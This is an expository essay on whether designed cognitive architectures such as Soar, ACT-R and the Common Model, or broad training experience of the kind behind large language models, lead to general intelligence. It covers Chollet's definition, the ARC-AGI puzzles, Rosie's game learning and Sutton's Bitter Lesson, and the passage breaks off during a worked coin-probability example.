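# Modular cognitive architectures, broad training experience and general intelligence

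## Cognitive architectures, general intelligence and the question between them

A cognitive architecture is a designer's specification of the fixed structures and processes of a mind, such as its memory systems, ways of learning and procedure for making decisions. Researchers in artificial intelligence and psychology have built them since the 1970s, some to explain how people think and some to make machines that can do what people do. General intelligence is competence across the range of human tasks, including the ability to learn unfamiliar ones efficiently. Researchers have long asked whether a system of designed parts can achieve it, and the question has become more pressing now that neural networks trained on enormous amounts of text can do many things their makers never programmed.

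The first part of the question is whether engineers can assemble a mind from separately designed modules, each with its own job. The second is whether such a mind must also learn from a very wide variety of situations, as people do from birth, before it becomes general. Someone may answer yes to both parts or to only one. Every adult has both inherited brain structure and decades of varied experience, so the human example does not settle the matter. *Cognitive Architectures*, an overview of the field, raises much the same two problems: how much of the intelligence lies in the architecture and how much in the particular model someone writes for it, and where the knowledge for each task comes from, since nobody programs it into people.

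### Architecture and variable content

*Cognitive architectures* (Langley, Laird and Rogers, 2009) defines an agent's architecture as whatever stays constant over time and across domains. This includes the short-term and long-term memories, the format of their contents, and the processes that use and change those contents, but not the beliefs and facts stored at a given moment. The paper compares this to a building, whose foundation, roof and rooms are architecture and whose furniture is not. Designers disagree about how much to fix in the architecture and how much to leave to knowledge. Planning, for example, could be a permanent mechanism or a set of rules that is part of the agent's knowledge.

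What corresponds to the furniture has a name in the work of Rosenbloom (2025), in *A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories*. He calls it variable content: the knowledge, skills and parameter values that an architecture needs before it can behave effectively. Architecture and variable content together make a system. His illustration is Newton's law of gravitation,

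F = G(m₁ × m₂)/r²

where the equation is the architecture, and the two masses, the distance and possibly the constant G are the variable content. With no values filled in, a student can still tell that heavier bodies attract each other more strongly and that distance weakens the pull, but cannot work out the pull between the Earth and the Moon. Minds are worse off than equations in this respect. An architecture without content typically shows little or no behaviour, so most tests of "an architecture" are really tests of a system. When the system fails, a mechanism may be missing, or only some knowledge.

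The same division applies to a large language model, the kind of neural network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Engineers design its pattern of connections and its training procedure. Training then sets the strengths of the connections, which are the variable content and can number in the trillions. In cognitive architectures, people have written much of the content by hand. Rosenbloom finds that these architectures are richer in mechanisms than language models but have far less content. A system is hand-built if people wrote its architecture and most of its knowledge.

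Content that nobody writes must come from training experience, which is everything a system learns from, whether text, images, instruction or its own actions and their results. The breadth of this experience is the variety of tasks and situations in it, as distinct from its amount. OpenAI Five, a program that the AI researcher François Chollet (2019) cites in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, had a vast amount of experience but hardly any breadth. It learned the video game Dota 2 from 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top players, but it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. Within days of its opening to the public, players well below champion level had found ways to beat it reliably.

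### Modular, hand-written and symbolic

A module is a part with its own function that exchanges limited information with other parts through an interface. In ACT-R, an architecture for modelling human behaviour, the modules for vision, movement, goals and factual memory each have a small buffer, and the rules that coordinate the modules work only on what the buffers hold. Modularity is a matter of degree, and other designs are less strict. *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures* (Langley, 2017) reports that most cognitive architectures have distinct modules, but that these usually read and alter the same memories.

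Modular, hand-written and symbolic are independent properties, although the best-known modular systems were also largely hand-written and worked with symbols. "Modular" describes how the parts connect, "hand-written" describes where the content came from, and "symbolic" describes the form of the content. Symbolic content consists of separate expressions, such as a rule that if the light is red the car should stop, whereas a neural network's content consists of numerical connection strengths. Soar, another long-lived architecture, forms new rules from problems it has solved, so symbolic content can also be learned. Spaun and Leabra are neural, yet Rosenbloom places them nearer to the tradition of cognitive architectures than to that of language models. ChatGPT is also modular. It combines several trained models of different sizes with a chat interface, content processing and web access, according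 to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts.

| Structure | Source of the content | Form of the content | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | Hand-written | Symbolic | An ACT-R model whose facts and rules a researcher typed in |
| Modular | Learned | Symbolic | A Soar agent's rules from its own problem solving |
| Modular | Learned | Mostly neural | The trained models that ChatGPT combines |
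| Uniform | Hand-written | Symbolic | A chatbot that consists of one long list of if/else answers |
| Uniform | Learned | Neural | A single language model on its own |

"Uniform" means only that no designer gave different parts of the system different functions. It leaves open whether training produces such parts by itself.

Engineers can train a system's modules separately and then connect them, or they can train the whole system on its final result, which is called end-to-end training. For example, a driving system might have one network that finds pedestrians and another that plans the route, each trained on its own data. Alternatively, a single training process might cover every step from camera image to steering.

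A broadly trained model is a neural network whose abilities come from training on very large and varied data or tasks. Put one or more of these into a designed architecture as modules, and the result is a hybrid system. (Langley uses "hybrid" in an older sense, for architectures that attach numerical scores to symbolic rules.)

### Two meanings of general intelligence

Some definitions of general intelligence concern what a system can do. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well ...". The test combines batteries that psychologists use on people, arranged by a standard theory of human abilities, and gives a score from 0 to 100 percent. The score does not depend on how the system acquired its abilities.

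Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns priors and experience into skill over a range of tasks that it did not know in advance. A prior is what a learner assumes or prefers before it sees the task's data, and it may come from evolution, a programmer or earlier learning.

His formal version separates the learner from what it produces. In training, the learner generates a "skill program", which responds to a situation in the task. The task returns a score and some feedback, and the learner revises itself and generates a new program for the next situation. After training, the last program responds to new situations without the learner's help, and its results measure skill. Intelligence is a property of the learner and depends on how much skill it produces relative to its priors and experience, with more credit when the new situations differ more from the practice. If two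 learners have similar priors and equal practice on unfamiliar tasks, the one that ends up more skilled is more intelligent.

On this account, a system can have skill with almost no intelligence. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, owed its skill to its programmers, and neither the program nor the knowledge of how to build it carried over to anything but similar board games. Skill can also come from data. Chollet describes a lookup table that stores a suitable action for each of a huge number of game situations and, in a new situation, uses the action stored for the most similar one. Given unlimited practice data, such a table could master any video game without getting any better at generalising. A table filled with data from a thousand games would have wide competence, but it would need as much data as ever to learn the next game.

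The opposite case is more familiar. A quick six-year-old learns efficiently but would still do badly on most of a test set to the standard of a well-educated adult. Schools more often call a child gifted for learning fast than for knowing many facts, a point that *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) takes from the psychologist Robert Sternberg.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that both kinds of definition can go wrong. A performance standard may be so loose that existing systems pass it trivially, while a learning-efficiency standard may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper on a test that Chollet helped to design, combines the two by defining AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. This definition still uses humans as the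 standard, and Chollet thinks that no absolute standard would make sense, since people are specialists as well. They are very good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than one of the simplest mechanical rules.

Transfer is the use of what a system has learned on some tasks to do better on others, and it connects wide competence with efficient learning. If transfer is strong, each new skill makes the next one easier to learn, and a system that has learned enough different things becomes a good learner. With weak transfer, the builders have to supply every skill separately, as with the lookup table. Much of the argument for broad experience depends on how strong transfer is.

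### Language models and the software around them

A neural network passes information through layers of simple connected units. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model receives text from across the internet and predicts each next word. An algorithm compares the prediction with the actual word and adjusts the connection strengths to reduce the error. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that pretraining uses billions or trillions of examples and runs for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The network learns as much grammar and chemistry as helps it predict, without anyone programming them in.

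Reinforcement learning comes next. The model produces its own answers, and training makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. The reward may reflect the preferences of human raters or come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. Developers also use this stage to train models to write out intermediate steps before they answer. So the training experience of a current model includes its own attempts and their results as well as text that people wrote.

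By itself, such a model only turns an input into an output. To book a flight or repair a program, it needs a harness, the software that supplies its prompts, memory and tools and runs its loop of actions. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, a glossary from the AI model host Hugging Face, uses "harness" more narrowly, for only the loop that calls the model, handles its requests for tools and determines when to stop. It calls the prompt and tool descriptions "scaffolding". *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from the AI developer Anthropic, treats the two words as synonyms and notes that testing an "agent" means testing the harness and the model together. The harness is designed structure, though often minimal, and it may contribute to a good result.

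### The ARC-AGI puzzles

Chollet published the first ARC-AGI puzzles, originally called ARC, in 2019 to measure efficient learning separately from accumulated skill. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, about three on average, in which a hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. One task requires extending a diagonal line until it rebounds from a red obstacle, and another requires completing a symmetrical pattern. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells and use ten colours. The test-taker must construct the entire answer grid, including its height and width, and only an exact match counts.

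The puzzles contain no words and require no school knowledge. They rely on a few priors that people may have from birth: that objects hold together and persist, that some things pursue goals, and the basics of number and geometry. Every task is different, and some are kept secret for official scoring. They are kept from developers as well as from the machine, because a programmer who had seen a puzzle could work out the solution and write it into the program.

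ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps the grids but requires longer chains of reasoning, in which the solver has to apply several rules in sequence or infer what symbols mean. An average task takes a person about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the first version.

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static puzzles with small turn-based games on a 64 by 64 grid. The player has a handful of keys and, in some games, can click on a cell. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal, so they have to find out by trial what each action does and what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

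The score for each level depends on how many actions the system takes compared with a strong human player who is also new to the game. The scoring rule divides the human's action count by the system's and squares the result, so a system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 earns (10/100)², or 1 percent. Reasoning between moves does not lower the score. The ARC Prize Foundation leaves harnesses out of its official scores because it does not want to measure the human ingenuity that went into them.

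This works only while the puzzles are unfamiliar. A model trained on millions of similar generated puzzles has little new to adapt to, so its score reflects training experience more than efficient learning.

### Three positions

Researchers who favour designing the architecture, such as Langley, hold that general intelligence depends on how memory, reasoning, learning and action work together, and that studying each ability in isolation can produce only narrow experts. Others rely on broad training and expect a fairly simple network to acquire the abilities and internal organisation it needs from enough varied experience. A third group wants to combine the two approaches, which Rosenbloom names as a promising path. A broadly trained model would supply the knowledge, and a designed architecture would supply what the model lacks, such as the ability to keep learning while it works.

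## The case for designing the architecture of a mind

Designers of cognitive architectures mostly trace their programme to Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence. In 1973 he told experimental psychologists, "You can't play twenty questions with nature and win." Psychologists at the time liked either-or questions about one small piece of the mind, such as whether people search their short-term memory one item at a time or all at once. They ran experiments until they had an answer, then moved on to another piece. Newell doubted that the answers would ever add up to an account of a mind, because hardly anyone was working out how the pieces acted together.

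Langley, in *Cognitive Architectures and General Intelligent Systems*, makes the same complaint about artificial intelligence. Researchers in vision, planning and language each studied one component of intelligence and seldom asked how it might interact with the others. This work produced many successful applications, but each had a narrow use. Newell proposed building complete models of intelligent behaviour, testing them on the same range of tasks that people handle, and judging them by their generality and flexibility instead of their success in a single domain. In *Soar*, Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1987) described the ultimate goal of such work as a foundation for a system capable of generally intelligent behaviour.

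Designers of cognitive architectures argue that designing the structure of a whole mind should lead to general intelligence, because even ordinary tasks require several abilities to work together. A robot told to fetch the cup it saw yesterday has to understand the sentence, recall the episode, plan a route and recognise the cup. If four teams have built these abilities on four different ways of representing a cup, the robot may have each ability and still be unable to do the task. People seem to do everything with one set of memories and one way of deciding, and they take up new tasks without anyone re-engineering them. The designers infer that the mind has a fixed structure, and that a machine with such a structure would need only new knowledge for a new task.

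Some researchers agree that we need a unified account of the mind but reject designing its parts to get one. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* objects that prospect theory, an influential account of how people make choices, has no bearing on how they learn, plan or explore. The paper's own unified model is Centaur, which Rosenbloom describes as a language model further trained on the results of 160 psychological experiments. So the need for a unified account isn't by itself a reason to design the parts of a mind.

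### Parts that depend on one another

Langley contrasts cognitive architectures with two other ways of building an intelligent system. In a multi-agent system, engineers write separate modules that send messages directly to each other. The architecture specifies the inputs, outputs and message format, but not how each module works internally, so teams can work independently and replace one large module with an equivalent one. A blackboard system also has separate modules, but they communicate through a shared short-term memory, which each module checks for patterns relevant to it.

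Newell wanted more than either of these. He thought early design decisions should heavily constrain later ones, so that the parts would depend on each other and the whole would amount to a theory of the mind. An architecture in his sense comes with its own programming language, so every agent written in it embodies the same assumptions.

Icarus, Langley's own architecture, shows how strict such assumptions can be. It has one long-term memory for concepts and another for skills, and every belief or goal in its short-term memory must be an instance of a long-term concept. In one application, Icarus drives a simulated car around a city and delivers packages. It cannot have the goal of driving in the right direction along a street unless it has a concept for that. This restriction helps Icarus learn. Langley and colleagues explain that when Icarus solves a problem, it stores the solution as a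 new skill under the goal concept that the skill achieves, and can then use the skill on similar problems.

This makes the position narrower than a general preference for modules. The multi-agent approach offers excellent modules behind clean interfaces, and Newell considered that insufficient.

### How Soar decides

Soar has been under development since the early 1980s. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), John Laird, one of Soar's creators, describes the current version, which has a working memory for the present situation and three long-term memories, for skills, facts and past episodes. Working memory holds what the agent perceives, its goals and its intermediate results, as small statements such as "block B is on the table". Skills are stored as if-then rules.

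Many rule-based programs pick one rule at each step and carry it out. In Soar, all the rules whose conditions hold fire at once, and each contributes a piece of knowledge to a decision. Soar chooses between operators, which can be physical actions, such as moving a block, or mental ones, such as looking up a fact. Some rules propose operators. Others add preferences about the proposals, for instance that one operator is better than another or that the agent should reject an operator. When no more rules fire, a fixed decision procedure uses the preferences to select one operator. Further rules then apply it by changing working memory or sending a command to the motors, and the cycle starts again.

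An impasse occurs in Soar when the rules propose no operator, propose several without determining which to choose, or cannot carry out the selected one. Soar then creates a substate, a temporary workspace linked to the original situation, in which the agent runs the same cycle to work out how to get past the impasse.

### A tie between two moves

The Soar manual uses a puzzle with three blocks, A, B and C, that all start on the table. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C. The manual's sample program lists the six possible moves and picks among them at random, so it never reaches an impasse. A slightly different program would show the whole cycle. It would propose only moves that put a block where it belongs in the finished tower, and it would have no rule for ranking them.

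1. Working memory contains the positions of the blocks and the goal. A rule adds that all three blocks are clear, meaning that nothing is on top of them.
2. The proposal rule fires twice, once for moving A onto B and once for moving B onto C. Both moves produce part of the tower.
3. No rule prefers either move. The decision procedure finds two acceptable operators and no ground for choosing, which is a tie, and Soar creates a substate.
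4. In the substate, the agent tries out each move on an internal copy of the situation. With A on B, block B is no longer clear, so the agent cannot move it onto C and has no proposals left. With B on C, it can still move A onto B, and that completes the tower.
5. The agent adds a preference to the original situation: moving B onto C is better. This breaks the tie. Soar selects the move, deletes the substate and carries the move out.
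6. Soar then traces back through the rules that led to the preference and collects the facts in the original situation on which it depended. These facts become the conditions of a new rule, with variables in place of the names of the blocks. If the goal is x on y on z, all three are clear, and the proposals are x onto y and y onto z, then prefer y onto z.

Soar's designers call the last step chunking. The next time the agent meets three blocks in this arrangement, whatever their names, the new rule fires during evaluation and prevents a tie, so the agent can react quickly instead of deliberating.

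The tie led the agent to look ahead, without a planning module written for that purpose. Impasses also break large tasks into smaller ones. No rule can carry out "clean the room" directly, so the agent reaches an impasse and turns to more basic operators. The agent also keeps responding to changes while it deliberates. If someone takes away all the blocks but one, the proposals that depended on the others disappear and so does the impasse. Designers see this as evidence for the approach, because a few mechanisms that fit together produce abilities that would otherwise each need a separate program.

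The example also shows a limit of chunking. The new rule followed from what the agent already knew about moving blocks, so the agent became faster without learning anything new about blocks. New knowledge has to come from perception, instruction or the results of the agent's actions. Soar has other mechanisms for learning some of it. It stores a snapshot of its situation after every decision, and it can adjust numerical preferences according to reward. It can't automatically learn general facts, although an agent can deliberately store them.

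### ACT-R and the strength of a memory

ACT-R has much the same main parts as Soar, but its designers accept tighter limits because it serves mainly to model human behaviour. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, identifies working memory as perhaps the most fundamental difference. Soar's working memory can grow without limit, while ACT-R's consists only of its modules' buffers. An ACT-R agent doing a long calculation therefore has to store intermediate results in long-term memory and retrieve them later. This is inconvenient for engineers, but it makes ACT-R more likely to capture how people manage with a small short-term memory.

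ACT-R fires one rule at a time. To add 3 and 4, one rule might request the sum from the memory for facts, which places "3 + 4 = 7" in its buffer, and another might then copy the 7 into the answer. With practice, ACT-R merges the two into a single rule that gives 7 without the retrieval. The merged rule starts with a low rating and replaces the old pair only after ACT-R has built it several times. Soar, by contrast, uses a new rule immediately. To make Soar reproduce human learning closely, researchers had to change it so that it also needed repetition.

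Which fact comes back from memory depends partly on its base-level activation, a number that rises with each use and fades with time:

B = ln(t₁^−d + t₂^−d + … + tₙ^−d)

Each t is the number of seconds since one of the n uses of the fact, and d is the decay rate, usually 0.5. If the agent used a fact 4 and 16 seconds ago, the terms are 1/√4 = 0.5 and 1/√16 = 0.25, so B = ln(0.75) = −0.29. Retrieval depends on how the fact's activation compares with that of other facts and with a threshold below which retrieval usually fails, so the minus sign has no meaning of its own.

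ACT-R uses this number to predict human memory performance. If nothing else adds to the activation, the retrieval time is proportional to e^−B, which here is 1.33. Without the earlier use, B would be ln(0.5) = −0.69 and the time would be proportional to 2, so the earlier use shortens the retrieval by a third. If the agent leaves the fact alone for another minute, B falls to −1.43. The retrieval then takes about three times as long as before and is more likely to fail. Researchers can check these predictions against people's reaction times and errors in memory experiments.

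Context also adds to the activation. Someone in a canoe who hears the word "bank" already has the river in mind. Activation spreads from "river" to the riverside meaning of "bank", making it easier to retrieve than the financial one.

Laird explains base-level activation as an estimate of how likely an item is to be useful in future. People tend to need an item again if they have needed it recently and often. ACT-R's designers built this regularity in as a prior, so an agent does not have to discover it. The formula illustrates the case for design, which is that a good architecture contains assumptions that hold for almost every task, and a learner that starts with them needs less experience.

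### The Common Model and the brain

By 2017 researchers were working on dozens of cognitive architectures. John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom, who between them had helped develop Soar, ACT-R and the newer Sigma, proposed that the field had been converging. They set out what an architecture for a humanlike mind must contain, in a statement now known as the Common Model of Cognition. In an article for The Conversation, they compare it to the Standard Model of particle physics.

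The Common Model has five components: perception, action, a long-term memory for facts and experience, a procedural memory for skills, and a working memory through which the others interact. The components run in parallel, but procedural memory selects only one internal action per cycle, which lasts about 50 milliseconds in models of human behaviour. Learning happens as a side effect of whatever the system is doing. Planning, language and reflection have no modules of their own and have to come from long sequences of these cycles.

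Agreement among designers would be stronger evidence if they had worked independently. Rosenbloom helped to create both Soar and Sigma, and Newell's ideas shaped much of the field. The brain offers a more independent check. Researchers have matched each component to a region, as *Increased Basal Ganglia Modulatory Effective Connectivity Observed in Resting-State fMRI* sets out:

| Component | Brain region |
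|---|---|
| Perception | Visual, auditory and other sensory cortex |
| Action | Motor cortex |
| Long-term memory | Hippocampus and medial temporal lobe |
| Procedural memory | Basal ganglia |
| Working memory | Prefrontal cortex |

If the Common Model describes the brain, these regions should influence one another along the paths that the model specifies. In a 2021 paper, Andrea Stocco and colleagues tested this using brain scans of 200 healthy young adults, recorded during seven kinds of task. The scans came from the Human Connectome Project, a large public collection. The researchers compared the Common Model with rival patterns of connections using dynamic causal modelling, a statistical method that estimates how strongly each region drives the others and how well each pattern accounts for the recorded activity. The Common Model fitted better than its rivals. Rosenbloom finds it notable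 that the Common Model's predictions beat standard models from neuroscience even though nobody had to implement it or give it any knowledge.

Sibert, Hake and Stocco later repeated the comparison with scans of people at rest. The Common Model again gave the best account, this time against six alternatives, so the original result is less likely to have depended on the choice of tasks.

Both tests show only that the Common Model did better than the other patterns the researchers tested. *Inferring a Cognitive Architecture from Multi-Task Neuroimaging Data* points out that a better candidate may have been missing. Five components allow 20 one-way connections, and since each may be present or absent, there are 2²⁰, or more than a million, possible patterns. The scans are also evidence only about how the human brain routes information. A machine with the same five parts and connections could still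 lack whatever makes people generally intelligent, such as strong enough learning mechanisms or enough knowledge.

### Rosie, an agent that learns games from instruction

The designers' best evidence on learning new tasks comes from Rosie, a Soar agent that people teach in English. *Learning Hierarchical Compositional Task Definitions through Online Situated Interactive Language Instruction* (Kirk, 2019) reports that Rosie can learn 60 games and puzzles, including Sudoku, the Tower of Hanoi, Othello, several kinds of solitaire and river-crossing puzzles. Rosie has learned games on a tabletop robot arm, on a mobile robot and in simulation. It has also learned tasks other than games, such as delivering objects and patrolling a building.

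In a lesson, the teacher and Rosie have a short conversation about a game set up in front of the agent. For noughts and crosses with coloured blocks, the teacher gives the goal as three captured locations in a line. Rosie has no definition of "captured" and asks for one. The teacher explains that a location is captured if it is below a red block. Rosie then asks about "in a line", and with that definition it can find the winning row on the board. It learns the legal moves and the ways to lose the same way. Chunking turns the definitions into rules, which Kirk found were about 20 times as fast as working through the definitions each time.

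*Learning Hierarchical Symbolic Representations to Support Interactive Task Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (Kirk and Laird, 2019) tested whether learning earlier games made later ones easier to teach. A program taught Rosie 40 of the games in 1,000 random orders, explaining a concept only if Rosie had not yet learned it. Rosie learned every game correctly in every order. Killer Sudoku, a variant in which groups of cells must add up to given sums, took 239 words to teach when it came first and, on average, less than a third as many when it came last. Sliding-tile puzzles took only 31 words by the end.

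This is real transfer from very little data, but it extends only as far as the games share definitions. The puzzle Frogs and Toads shares only one taught concept, "clear", with the other games, and it took almost as long to explain after 39 other games as before them. Kirk and Laird saw almost no transfer when they taught small groups of unrelated games. Rosie builds up a vocabulary, but being taught a variety of games does not make it noticeably better at learning something unfamiliar.

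Each word in these experiments also had only one meaning, which is rarely true elsewhere. Kirk and Laird showed in separate case studies how Rosie handles ambiguous words. If "clear" could mean "uncovered" or "unmarked", Rosie works out both readings and asks a question to tell which is meant, such as whether the board has one clear location or five.

Rosie learns the rules of a game more than the skill of playing it. It solves puzzles by systematic search, which can take a long time, and in games against an opponent it looks only one move ahead. Its builders also gave it a good deal of knowledge at the start: a parser for a restricted form of English, the ability to recognise colours, shapes, sizes and spatial relations, functions such as counting and adding, and the effects of moving a block or writing a number. Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, this prior knowledge counts against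 the achievement. The designers can reply that the same knowledge served for 60 games, and that by the end Kirk could often add a new game without changing the system.

### Components that make up for each other's weaknesses

Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence" and leads the OpenCog project, makes a more specific case for integration, which he calls cognitive synergy. In his designs, different kinds of memory each have their own learning or reasoning method. When any of these methods works alone, the number of possibilities it has to search grows explosively with the size of the problem. Goertzel claims that the right components can help one another overcome this. A logical reasoner may have far too many inferences to choose from, but a mechanism that tracks which facts have recently been useful can narrow them down. A search through possible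 programs may find a pattern that the reasoner can then check. Each method needs some way to detect that it is stuck and to pass on the problem in a form that another method can use.

Soar's impasses work on a similar principle, since Soar turns to planning or a search of memory when its rules fail. Goertzel expects much larger gains when the methods differ more deeply. He has also suggested that the gains may appear only once nearly all the components are in place, so a system with half of them may do no better than a simple specialised program. If so, the decades of partial systems that stayed narrow are weaker evidence against the approach than they seem. But the suggestion also makes the claim hard to refute, because a defender can blame any failure on a missing component. To test it fairly, someone would have to specify the full set in advance, or show in a working system that removing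 one component damages the others by more than its own contribution.

A mind's architecture can be designed without writing any of its knowledge by hand. In 2022 Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer who was then chief AI scientist at Meta, published a plan for a machine with six modules, nearly all of them trainable neural networks. A perception module estimates the current state of the world, and a world model predicts what will follow from an action. A cost module measures how bad a state is for the machine, an actor proposes actions, a short-term memory records states and costs, and a configurator adjusts the other modules to the task at hand.

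To plan, the actor looks for a series of actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on that makes the total predicted cost

C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)

as small as possible, where each state s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) is the world model's prediction from the state and action before it. Since the modules are differentiable, meaning that the system can calculate how a small change in any action would alter the total, it can improve the whole plan step by step instead of trying actions at random. After enough practice it can train a reactive network to produce good actions directly, which does for a neural system roughly what chunking does for Soar. The designers fix only one part of the content, the built-in component of the cost module, which determines the machine's basic drives. LeCun's paper was a proposal without a working system behind it, so it does not show that this particular structure is sufficient.

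### How much experience a designed mind should need

If the position is right, an agent should need only modest experience once the mechanisms are in place. It should learn a new task from some instruction and a few attempts, as an adult does, and keep what it learns for later tasks. The Common Model's originators point to Rosie as a step in this direction and contrast it with systems that need enormous amounts of data. A wide range of failures should also result from an identifiable missing mechanism, and adding that mechanism should help with many tasks at once.

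LeCun accepts only part of this. His world model would have to learn how the world behaves from a great deal of observation, much of it video, before the machine could plan well. He expects the machine to need little further training to learn new skills after that. His example is a teenager who learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice, after many years of learning how objects move.

Laird has assessed Soar against 15 capabilities that he considers important for a humanlike agent, many of them from a list that Newell drew up in 1990. He judged that Soar agents achieve eight to a significant extent and five partially, but lack a sense of self and a base of core and commonsense knowledge. He adds that a harsher judge would mark many of the eight as partial, because a few demonstrations of an ability do not show that it extends to every task. He leaves open whether Soar lacks common sense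 because it has no inborn knowledge of the kind that some psychologists attribute to infants, or because its memories and learning mechanisms cannot acquire and use such knowledge. If only the knowledge is missing, the architecture may be sound and Soar's builders have to find a source for it, but extra experience would not make up for inadequate mechanisms.

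## The case that general intelligence comes from broad experience

If an architecture such as Soar lacks common sense, experience is the obvious place to get it. People acquire theirs over years of looking, handling, talking, reading and making mistakes, and some researchers think that this variety is what makes people generally intelligent. A machine would then need a similar variety, and a good design for its memories and decisions could not replace it. In its simplest form, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

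1. People are generally intelligent because they learn from very broad experience.
2. Hand-built architectures do not get such experience.
3. Therefore, hand-built architectures will not become generally intelligent.

The researchers who hold some version of this view give different reasons for it, and they disagree about what experience is.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, made the best-known case against building knowledge into machines in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Looking back over 70 years of AI research, he found that researchers repeatedly built their own understanding of a subject into their programs. This helped at first, and they enjoyed it, but progress leveled off, and the breakthrough eventually came from a general method that used far more computation. Because computing gets cheaper so quickly, methods that can keep using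 more of it overtake those that depend on human knowledge. Sutton identifies search and learning as the two methods that seem to scale without limit.

He gives four cases. Most computer chess researchers had tried to capture what strong players understand about the game, but the program that beat Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Go programs followed the same course 20 years later, and also learned from self-play. In the 1970s DARPA, the American defence research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Programs that used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract lost to statistical methods that did more calculation. Computer vision programs once searched images for edges and cylinders, but neural networks have since replaced nearly all of that work.

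Sutton infers that the contents of minds are too complex for anyone to write down. He wants researchers to stop building in their own ideas about space, objects or other agents, and to build only methods that let a machine discover these things.

This argument is mainly about computation and hardly involves breadth. The chess and Go programs in his examples were narrow, and Chollet uses the same 1997 chess program to show that a system can be very skilled with almost no intelligence. So the history supports the claim that, within a given field, search and learning eventually beat hand-written knowledge. The argument extends to general intelligence only if the contents of a whole mind are at least as hard to write down as an understanding of Go, and a learner can find them only in experience as broad as what the mind has to handle. That seems plausible, but four examples of single skills do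 not establish it.

The cases also don't rule out all built-in design. Sutton notes that modern vision networks keep convolution, in which the network applies the same small pattern detector at every position in an image. People built in this assumption about images, and it has scaled well. In 2025 Sutton told Patel in *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview, that the lesson was an observation about 70 years of history and need not apply to the next 70.

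### Task-based and generalisation-based AI

There are two ways to make a machine that can do many things, and breadth of experience matters more in the second. In the task-based approach, developers optimise a system separately for each task, much as someone has to design each electrical appliance even though electricity is a very general technology. In the generalisation-based approach, the system takes up new tasks with little or no specific training because it can draw on what it learned from other tasks. An early example is GPT-2, a 2019 language model trained only to predict the next word, which did well on several language tests that nobody had trained it for.

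The difference is one of degree, since people can divide up tasks in many ways. A Go program that practises against itself and then plays a human can be described as repeating the same task or as transferring its skill to a slightly different one. MuZero, a Google DeepMind system that learned Atari games, chess and Go, is also hard to classify. Patel raised with Sutton the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that MuZero was a general method for producing specialised agents, because its makers had to train a separate copy for each game. Sutton replied that its makers had never tried to make one agent for all the games. He thinks an agent, like a person, lives in one world, and chess and Atari are just situations it encounters there.

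The task-based approach can work well where data are plentiful, but it has more trouble with a job such as running a company. A chief executive chooses a strategy, hires people and writes speeches, and each decision depends on the industry, the competitors, the government and the mood of the staff. Nobody can simulate all this realistically, and there have been too few chief executives to provide the data for a method that may need billions of practice steps. Yet people manage the job, mostly with skills from training that had hardly anything to do with companies. The AI researcher Richard Ngo (2019) writes in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that humans trained on the world, both as a species and as individuals, by interacting with it in a fairly unconstrained way.

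General intelligence combines wide competence with efficient learning. The task-based approach could produce wide competence, but the resulting system would be like Chollet's lookup table, which needs as much data as ever for the next task. Only the generalisation-based approach could also produce efficient learning, and it depends entirely on transfer.

### How breadth could produce generality

One explanation of such transfer treats a new task as something to identify. Suppose a learner has trained on many tasks and now meets an unlabelled one. It has seen some examples, D, and must predict the answer y to a new case x. An ideal learner would use

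p(y|x,D) = Σ_T p(y|x,T) p(T|D)

where the sum runs over all the tasks T that the learner considers possible. The term p(T|D) is the probability that the task at hand is T, given the examples, and p(y|x,T) is the probability of the answer if it is. The learner therefore averages the predictions of all the tasks and gives more weight to those that fit the examples. If a text reads "cat, chat; dog, chien; house," then a list of French translations fits it much better than most other kinds of text, and "maison" becomes the likely next word without anyone mentioning translation. A neural network follows this rule only roughly, and nobody gives it a list of tasks. Its training determines which tasks it can recognise and how common it expects them to be.

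Coins make the effect of breadth easy to calculate. One learner has only ever met two kinds of coin, equally common, with heads rates of 0.2 and 0.8. A new coin gives 6 heads in 10 tosses. Each head is four times as likely from the 0.8 coin as from the 0.2 coin, and each tail is four times as likely from the 0.2 coin. Four of the heads cancel the four tails, which leaves a factor of 4² = 16 in favour of the 0.8 coin. The learner gives that coin a probability of 16/17, or 0.94, and predicts heads on the next toss with probability

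0.94 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.2 = 0.76

After 60 heads in 100 tosses, the factor is 4²⁰, about a trillion, and the prediction stays at 0.80. The true rate is probably near 0.6, but the learner doesn't consider a coin with that rate, so more evidence only makes it more confident in the wrong answer.

Another learner has trained on coins with every rate of heads from 0 to 1, all equally common. The sum then becomes an integral, and the predicted chance of heads on the next toss is (heads + 1)/(tosses + 2). This learner predicts 7/12, or 0.58, after 6 heads in 10 tosses and 61/102, or 0.60, after 60 heads in 100.

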